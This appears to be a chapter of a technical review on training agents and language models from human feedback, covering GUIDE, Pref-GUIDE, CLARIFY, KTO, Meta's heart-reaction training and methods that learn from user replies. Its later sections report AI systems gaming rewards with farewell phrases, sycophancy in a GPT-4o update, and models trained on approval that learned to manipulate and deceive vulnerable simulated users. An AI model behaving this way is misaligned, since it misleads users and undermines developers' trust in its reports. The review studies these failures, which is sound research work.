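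*GUIDE* (2024), by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, also keeps the effort low, by collecting feedback continuously instead of asking for it. The trainer watches the agent play and hovers the mouse over a window, higher or lower according to how well the agent is doing. The computer records a value between −1 and +1 at every step, so the trainer doesn't have to find a button and the system doesn't have to interpret missing feedback. But if the trainer forgets to move the mouse for a few seconds, the computer keeps recording the last rating.

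GUIDE treats this value as a reward and adds it to the game's own:

r = r_human + r_game.

Earlier sections showed how an agent that adds up praise can learn to delay finishing its task. Two of the three games in the study happen to guard against this. The agent searches a maze for a treasure in one and for a hiding opponent in the other. Every step subtracts 1 point and praise adds at most 1, so the total can't be positive until the agent reaches the target.

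While the trainer is present, a second neural network learns to imitate the feedback. For each step, its loss is the distance between its prediction and the trainer's value f:

loss = ‖Ĥ(s, a) − f‖.

When the trainer leaves, this network takes over and the agent keeps learning. GUIDE handles delay by shifting all feedback earlier by a fixed time, 1 second in the mazes and 2 seconds in a bowling game. The researchers chose these values by trying the system themselves.

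Fifty adults with no training in the algorithm took part. Ten minutes of their feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with the same learning algorithm without a trainer. In the mazes, GUIDE outperformed an improved version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

These results show that feedback from ordinary people can speed up a hard search, but not that the continuous scale was responsible, because GUIDE also differs from the TAMER version in other ways, including its use of the game's reward. A fair test would compare GUIDE using continuous feedback with GUIDE using a three-button version of the same feedback.

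Before the games, each person took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mental rotation. The 15 with the best results trained better agents, so the trainer evidently mattered. It isn't clear how strong the relationship is, because Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 between test ranking and agent performance, and such a coefficient can't exceed 1.

### Comparing scores only with their neighbours

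The imitating network has trouble when people's standards change during training. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) searched the 50 recordings for similar-looking moments at least 100 steps apart and found very different feedback for them. They suspect that people praise exploration early in training and later expect the agent to head for the goal.

Suppose the agent mostly retraced its steps early on, when the trainer was generous and gave such moves 0.3. Now it mostly explores new corridors, and the trainer, who has become stricter, gives those moves −0.1. A network trained on these scores will predict a higher score for retracing, even though the trainer would have given exploring 0.4 more than retracing at any single moment.

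Pref-GUIDE therefore uses only the order of scores given close together in time. It takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher score counts as preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the range (0.1 on this scale), in which case the pair counts as a tie. Changes in the rater's standards over minutes hardly affect comparisons within five seconds.

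A new reward model then learns from the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and is also the usual basis for training language models on human preferences. If the model gives behaviour A the reward r(A) and behaviour B the reward r(B), the predicted probability that the trainer prefers A is

P = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)].

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same result. The loss for one pair is

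−[y log P + (1 − y) log (1 − P)],

where the label y is 1 if the trainer preferred A, 0 if the trainer preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie.

Ji and Chen used the existing recordings, so no new trainers took part, and compared how the agents did after the trainer had left. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best in the tests, agents trained on pairs beat GUIDE's agents in all three games. Removing either the short window or the range for ties made the agents trained on pairs worse. With feedback from all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Short windows protect against slow changes in a trainer's standard, but not against inattentive trainers. The window and the tie range were the same for everyone, and Ji and Chen suggest fitting them to each person in a warm-up phase.

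The conversion discards how good the moves were overall, so if the agent does badly for five seconds, the pairs record only which of its bad moves were less bad. White and colleagues criticize comparisons in general for the same reason, since a trainer can't answer that A is better than B but both are poor. Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback.

### When the trainer can't tell two behaviours apart

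Comparisons avoid the question of what a score of 6 means, but sometimes the two behaviours are about equally good. If the interface requires a choice, the trainer guesses, and the guess looks the same as a firm preference. An "equal" or "can't tell" option prevents this, but the designer then has to decide what the agent should learn from that answer.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the trainer skip unclear pairs and is designed to ask about fewer of them. It uses earlier answers to learn a position for every clip in an abstract space. One loss pushes the clips of a clear pair apart and pulls those of a skipped pair together. On its own, this loss can move many clips to the same point, because it does not take into account which clip was better.

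A second loss adds that information by comparing two clear pairs at a time. It favors placing the two winners close to each other and the two losers close to each other, with winners far from losers. Suppose the winners lie at 3.0 and 2.6 on a line and their respective losers at 0 and 0.5. The distances from each winner to the other pair's loser are then 2.5 and 2.6, which add up to 5.1. The distance between the winners and the distance between the losers add up to only 0.9. The loss favors a wider gap between these two sums. Because each training example combines two pairs, 100 clear answers yield 4,950 examples.

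To choose the next question, CLARIFY checks whether earlier pairs of clips separated by the same distance were mostly clear or mostly skipped. It favours distances with many clear answers but keeps some variety. A simpler rule that always chose the distance most likely to give a clear answer lowered the success rate on a dial-turning task from 77.5% to 61.3%, probably because the questions became too similar.

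In simulations, a programmed teacher skipped any pair whose true returns were too close. In the dial task, it could answer 76% of CLARIFY's questions but only 32% of those from OPRL, which asks about the pairs on which several copies of its reward model disagree most. The teacher often can't judge the pairs that models disagree on, which matters because such disagreement is a popular guide to informative questions.

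People then compared clips of a simulated walking figure, with 100 answers per run and three runs for each method.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that people could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true returns | 87% | 67% |
| Average return of the trained agent | 421 | 266 |

The test is small, but its results are consistent with the simulations. In a separate check, people answered more questions, and more accurately, when the true returns were further apart.

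However, an agent that asks only about large differences may never learn the small ones, which could matter once all its behaviour is fairly good. A trainer can also skip a pair of clips for reasons other than similarity. If the arm carries the cup fast through the middle of the table in one clip and slowly along the edge in the other, a trainer may be unable to choose because each has a different fault. CLARIFY would then place the two clips close together, even though they are very different.

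### A tie, an unsure trainer and two trainers who disagree

With the Bradley–Terry loss, a training step on each answer changes the difference r(A) − r(B) in proportion to y − P. In the earlier example, the model predicts a preference for A with P = 0.73.

| Answer | Label y | Push on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "A is better" | 1 | +0.27 |
| "They are equally good" | 0.5 | −0.23 |
| "I can't tell" | None | 0 |
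| 35 of 50 trainers prefer A | 0.7 | −0.03 |
| 25 of 50 trainers prefer A | 0.5 | −0.23 |

A trainer who declares a tie is judging the behaviour in two clips to be equally good, so if the model favoured one clip, it should bring the two rewards together. An unsure trainer has not made that judgement, perhaps because the clip was too short or the trainer looked away. The agent should then leave the rewards unchanged and ask again in another way. A label of 0.5 would erase a difference that the agent may have learned correctly from clearer answers.

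Each of the two methods above applies one of these interpretations to every unclear pair. Pref-GUIDE turns small differences into ties. CLARIFY leaves skipped pairs out of the reward model and uses them only to arrange the clips. With separate buttons for "equal" and "can't tell", the designer would not have to guess which the trainer meant, provided trainers used the buttons as intended.

Labels between 0.5 and 1 can also express a degree of preference. A designer might use 0.7 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better", which would push the model towards reward differences of about 0.85 and 2.94. In the formula, however, 0.7 means that the trainer would choose A seven times out of ten. A trainer may be certain that A is better but find the difference tiny, so the choice between 0.7 and 0.95 again depends on what the number is taken to mean.

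A label of 0.7 is easier to interpret with several trainers. The second version of Pref-GUIDE trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. Each model then votes on every pair, including pairs from other people's sessions, and the share of votes becomes the label. If 35 models score A higher, the label is 0.7, and the combined model learns to score A moderately higher. A majority vote would round the label to 1, and training would keep pushing the rewards apart.

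In both mazes, agents trained on these shares beat agents trained on majority votes and agents trained on everyone's data in one pool. They also beat agents trained with a reward that experts had written based on distances and explored area. With shares, choosing good trainers brought almost no benefit. The votes of all 50 people worked about as well as those of the best 15, since a careless trainer's errors tend to cancel out when 49 others vote.

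But not all disagreement is error. The table gives the same label and the same push to a tie and to a 25–25 split. If all 50 people find two routes equally good, the robot can take either, but if half insist on speed and half on care, every choice will annoy 25 people. An agent that learns from one combined reward can't distinguish these situations, and neither can a chat assistant that learns from a thumbs-up from one user and a thumbs-down from another. The 50 separate models preserve the difference, so a robot that kept them could find out who is in the room before choosing a route, much as Cobot mixed its users' preferences according to who was present.

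## 2024–2026: Learning from the reactions of language-model users

A chat assistant can collect far more reactions than any robot in a laboratory. Products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI let users rate an answer with a tap, and users also complain, ask again or say thanks in writing. The learning problem is the same as before. The state is the conversation so far, and each action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token.

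Developers could not easily use these taps at first, because the standard training methods need comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between two answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of choices without a separate reward model. A user who taps "thumbs up" has normally seen only one answer, so the tap does not provide a comparison.

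### KTO: learning from one verdict at a time

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a loss typically weighs about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

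KTO applies this to an answer y to a request x in three steps. First, it measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original. Second, it subtracts a reference point z₀, which is roughly the average of r over the answers that the model would now give. Third, it turns the difference into a value between 0 and λ with the logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve:

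v = λ σ(β (r − z₀)) for a good answer, and

v = λ σ(β (z₀ − r)) for a bad one.

The loss is the average of λ − v, so training makes good answers more probable than the reference point and bad ones less probable. The setting β controls how quickly the curve flattens. λ can differ for good and bad labels, which lets a designer give more weight to the rarer label.

Suppose β and λ are both 1 and z₀ is 0.2. The last column shows the slope of the curve, which determines how strongly one label changes the model.

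| Change in the answer's probability | Loss if "good" | Loss if "bad" | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Twice as probable | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 100 times as probable | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the last row, a "bad" label produces a large loss but barely changes the model. This protects the model against a stray click on an answer that many other labels have supported, but it also makes KTO respond weakly to a justified complaint about a habit the model has learned thoroughly.

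In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even with up to 90% fewer good examples. This matters because users don't press "good" and "bad" buttons equally often. But in the main comparison, the labels came from splitting existing preference pairs, with the preferred answer marked "good" and the other "bad". Those labels are cleaner than ordinary users' clicks. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that no single loss is best in every setting.

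*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. Neither extension changes what a label can convey. KTO assumes that a user judges an answer against all the answers the model might have given, but it provides no way to tell whether a particular user did so.

### What Meta's model learned from hearts

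Meta tried live user reactions on a large scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, a heart that users can add by pressing and holding a message, partly because its sentiment seemed unambiguous. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was also associated with 8% higher odds that a user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

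Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart reaction. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million messages, 10% of which had a heart, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one. They counted every message without a heart as 0, whatever the user's reason for not giving one. KTO, by contrast, learns only from labeled answers.

This crude treatment of silence worked well for predicting hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to attract hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

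| Version | Weight of helpfulness, safety and hearts | Change in the rate of hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% |

If the baseline rate was one in a thousand, a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Their summary claims that the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both new versions scored lower than the baseline on the reward models for both, and the aggressive version scored lowest on helpfulness. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone.

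Giving hearts too much weight also led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. The model began to end its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give hearts when they end a conversation warmly, so a farewell attracts hearts even if the conversation was of little use. The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data for safety hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

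### A clear signal of the wrong thing

A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was true, pleasant or brief, just as "bad" could refer to any of three faults of the arm with the cup. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to a short, accurate and encouraging answer about whether her business plan is sound. If she then gives a thumbs-down when the assistant briefly and accurately points out a serious flaw in her next plan, that would suggest she had been rewarding pleasantness.

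The feedback is now less ambiguous, but an assistant that acts on it will become a worse adviser. Better interpretation cannot solve this problem, because the assistant has already interpreted the user's likes correctly. Similarly, Meta's reward model predicted heart reactions accurately, and the problem was treating a heart as a measure of a good answer.

The resulting behaviour is usually called sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) defines it as optimising for user approval over truth, safety or the proper limits of the assistant's role. For each value studied, the paper uses a language model to rate how likely a judge would be to make a model more sycophantic by giving that value too much weight. One question in the rating is whether an answer could satisfy the value without being sycophantic. For example, an answer can be both warm and accurate, so warmth becomes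 a problem only if training rewards it at the expense of accuracy.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

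This account does not isolate the effect of the clicks, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. It does show that users' approval can mislead a second time, when a developer decides whether to release a model. Small live tests suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

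In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train models on the approval of users simulated by other language models. Some of the trained models encouraged harmful habits in therapy-like conversations or falsely told users that a booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards the rest. Adding safety training or filtering the data with a judge model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

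The researchers chose how their simulated users would react, so the experiments cannot show how often real people reward such behaviour, but they do show why an average can hide it. If an assistant deceives 2% of its users and treats the other 98% well, a random sample of 50 conversations contains only one bad case on average.

### What users write next

Written replies can give details that a feedback button cannot. For example, "Could you label the y-axis?" identifies the fault in a chart and how to correct it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied replies in two large collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. People in LMSYS mostly test and compare models. WildChat, collected from a service that offered free access to GPT models in return for the logs, reflects everyday needs more closely.

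In 109 conversations, Liu and colleagues labelled each user message after the first. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

Praise was also a questionable signal to train on. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from users who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. The meaning of such praise is clear enough, but a developer would not want a model to learn from it.

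Finding feedback automatically was also difficult. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in a conversation, about 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback, and it missed 64% of the messages that were. Any method that starts from such labels inherits these errors.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to each request that had drawn a complaint, using either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these answers and compared the results with those from KTO, which used only the labels. These are the scores for training on WildChat, with GPT-4 as the judge.

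| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint ignored | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, but worsened them on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows the instructions less closely. Much of the improvement in the last two rows comes from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, and would have happened without any user feedback.

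A user's complaint may reflect personal preference more than a fault in the answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model that learns to apply this correction to everyone will give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model check which complaints should apply to all users with the same request, and only 47.9% passed. The rest may still help adapt an assistant to one person.

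Don-Yehiya and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to help. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. For 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the larger model dealt with the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

Yet a judge model generally preferred the revisions written without feedback. To see whether the judge was mistaken, the researchers looked at cases where only the revision written with feedback had solved the problem. With real complaints, the judge chose the successful revision only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge tended to favour changes of style over the changes of substance that feedback had more often produced.

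This offers another explanation for the poor results of Liu and colleagues, who also relied on models as judges. But the evidence from real users has weaknesses. A revision counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. And when a person checked 63 of these decisions, agreement with the automatic check was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For artificial errors, where the researchers knew the correct answer, kappa was 0.81. That part of the study is more convincing, although a language model wrote both the errors and the complaints.

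### Rereading the answer after the reply

Reducing a written reply to a label or a score discards most of its content. Several methods from 2026 try to preserve it. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains a personal assistant during use on repeated questions, corrections and explicit feedback. According to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model turns the verdict in a reply into a number, and a second process turns any advice into hints that show how each token should have differed. Sophie's trainers needed a second mouse button to keep guidance apart from feedback, whereas OpenClaw-RL's software separates the two after the user has written them in one sentence.

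Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with the judge. They observe that a language model can often correct its answer after it has read a complaint, and they use the difference between the two situations for training:

1. The model gives an answer y to the conversation x.
2. The user replies with a message o.
3. The same model receives x again, together with o and an instruction to let this future message guide its answer.
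4. Without writing anything new, it computes how probable each token of the old answer would be now that it has seen the reply.
5. Training makes a token more probable if the reply has raised its probability, and less probable if the reply has lowered it.

The signal for the token yᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

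In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a "yes" or "no". The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no. Suppose the probabilities are as follows.

| Token | Before the reply | After the reply | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| The comma after it | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| "water" | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.47 |

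For the comma, the calculation is log(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ −1.79. The complaint therefore mainly lowers the probability of the comma, where the answer should have stopped, and slightly raises that of the correct "YES". A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have made all of its tokens less probable. This is a new way to deal with target ambiguity, in which the model infers from the wording of the complaint which part of the answer it concerns.

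Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the log-ratio as an advantage. Their update has the same form as COACH's, with the log-ratio replacing the trainer's feedback f. In the simple scheme used earlier to explain COACH, with a learning rate of 0.05 and two options (continue with a comma or stop), a signal of −1.79 would lower the probability of the comma from 0.60 to about 0.58, and many similar complaints would lower it further.

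This procedure is also a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's probabilities. Here the teacher is the model after it has read the reply, and the student is the same model without the reply. If the model had stopped after "YES", the log-ratio would have been log (0.9 / 0.4) ≈ +0.81. The average log-ratio, weighted by how often the model would make each choice, is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81 ≈ −0.75. Without the minus sign, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Training reduces the divergence towards 0, where the model would answer the same way with or without the reply.

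If the user changes the subject, the probabilities should hardly change. In one example, the user asks "What is 27\*4?" after the assistant has drafted an e-mail, and the log-ratios are close to 0 throughout. The method learns nothing from a user who leaves, whether satisfied or annoyed, because there is no next message. Of about 20,000 conversations in the collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, roughly 6,000 ended after the first answer and were excluded for this reason.

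### Real conversations and simulated tastes

The remaining 14,000 conversations, selected from WildChat, provided about 50,000 replies from real users. Training the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on them raised its score on all five tests.

| Test | Before | After, selected conversations | After, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
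| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations contain signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for revision, and make up about 3% of WildChat. A random sample of the same size produced smaller gains and slightly lowered the score for mathematics and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the model can already interpret replies reliably.

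Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the assistant's answers in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement cannot have come from copying those answers. However, the users had been replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to Qwen3-4B, so the experiment could not show whether people's standards or the tone of their complaints change as an assistant improves.

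The experiments on adapting to one person did include such exchanges, but only with simulated users. One language model played a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, and another learned from its replies. After 50 exchanges, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. This rose to more than 95% after 200 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon changed its style to match.

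This handles a change of mind better than the coached robot's rule of discarding contradictions would have. But the simulated user was an unusually good trainer, because she had a fixed profile, commented on nothing outside it and replied every time. The model that played her also judged the results, using the same profile and under instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The test therefore shows that the method can learn a consistent taste quickly, but not how well it copes with a person who is distracted, inconsistent or wrong.

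Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the method to serve users. Under idealised assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals, on average, the user's hidden reward for it minus a correction term. One assumption is that the model updates on the reply according to Bayes' rule, which can produce the opposite of what the user wants. If users complain about length only after long answers, such a complaint is evidence that the answer was long, so Bayes' rule would make a long answer more probable. The method works in practice because the instruction presents the reply as guidance for a better answer, and the model does not use it to guess the old answer.

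Even if the theory held exactly, the method would maximise what the user wants. Suppose a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and her reply lowers the model's probability for "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.30. The log-ratio is −1.15, so training pushes the model towards the error. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish benign signals from hostile ones, and that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the model's instruction, but did not test this.

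Kleine Buening and colleagues' method resembles Grüneberg and Suzuki's self-referential processing, although the later paper does not draw the comparison. In both cases, the agent processes a signal with its own model before the signal changes its behaviour. But the coached robot can only use or ignore a signal, whereas the language model compares two versions of its own behaviour and produces a graded result for every token. The language model can also interpret many replies without calibration or the known poor policy that interaction-grounded learning needs, because it has already learned from text how people express approval and annoyance. Unlike the robot, it has no separate record of the user's earlier verdicts against which to check a surprising one, apart from what remains in the conversation.

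### When a model shares its judge's blind spots

In this method, the model that made the mistake also interprets the complaint. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from feedback in words, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer, especially in smaller models. If an error comes from missing knowledge, a model cannot find it by rereading its answer. Using several models as critics does not help much if they share biases, because they tend to agree on the same mistake.

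Don-Yehiya and colleagues took faulty answers that a small model had repaired only with feedback, and asked a larger model to choose between the repaired and unrepaired versions. The larger model chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have made the repair without feedback, but in only 72.2% of cases where it would have needed the feedback too. A model is therefore a less reliable judge in the cases where a user's complaint adds the most information.

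This does not rule out learning from self-reflection if something outside the model supplies the facts. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt programming tasks and then explain what had gone right or wrong. They trained it only on the explanations. On a test of 500 tasks, the share it solved rose from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates, while a standard reinforcement learning method reached 48.0% after 40. The two scores differed by only six tasks, but the standard method took more than six times as long to reach 48.0% as the new method took to reach 49.0%.

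Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, have an agent score its own progress after each attempt at a task, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated shop. It earns an extra reward of

max(φ − Φ, 0),

where φ is its own estimate of how much of the task it completed, and Φ is its best average success rate on that task so far. A failed attempt with a φ of 0.6 and a Φ of 0.4 still earns 0.2. An agent could exploit this by overrating itself. In one version, Zhang and colleagues therefore also reward the agent for its reflection, but only if its verdict of success or failure matches what really happened.

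No human trainer took part in either study. The agents could see the results of their actions, and whether a program runs does not depend on the agent's opinion of it. Tayal and colleagues regard such outside evidence as the remedy for circular self-criticism, but point out that a model can still misidentify the cause of an error when the error message is accurate, and that many tasks have no such test. No program can check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, so the assistant has to rely on people's reactions, which can be ambiguous.

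### What the answer to a question is worth

An assistant can ask a user to clarify an unclear reaction. One comparison by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gives an idea of how much the answer might help, although they did not test clarifying questions. They gave the two models complaints about the same kinds of artificial error, varied the amount of detail, and recorded how often the revision solved the problem.

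| Feedback | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to correct it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row corresponds to a thumbs-down. If the assistant asked "What was wrong?" and the user named the problem, the success rate would rise by about 3 points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller one. If the user also explained the solution, it would rise by about 6 and 21 points, respectively. A capable model can find most of these errors by itself, so answering the question would often take the user more effort than it saves. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the complaints came from the same model that had inserted the errors and knew exactly what they were, while real users may know only that an answer looks odd.

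Asking a question is more promising when only the user knows the missing information. An assistant cannot infer from a request for a pasta recipe that the user is vegan, but it can ask before giving the recipe. The answer then applies to that conversation, and the assistant does not have to learn a rule about pasta that would be wrong for users who are not vegan. A model rewarded in training for guessing such preferences correctly may make the same guesses about users who have stated exactly what they want. Liu and colleagues explain part of the decline on WildBench this way.

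The assistant can also ask the user what a thumbs-up meant. If it offers "true", "pleasant" and "brief" as explanations, one honest choice is enough to identify the right one. It only needs to ask when the explanations call for different behaviour in future. Few users may answer, however, given that only one Meta AI message in a thousand receives a heart.

The user with the flawed business plan might honestly choose "pleasant". The designer would then know what her thumbs-up meant, but would still have to decide whether the assistant should learn from it.
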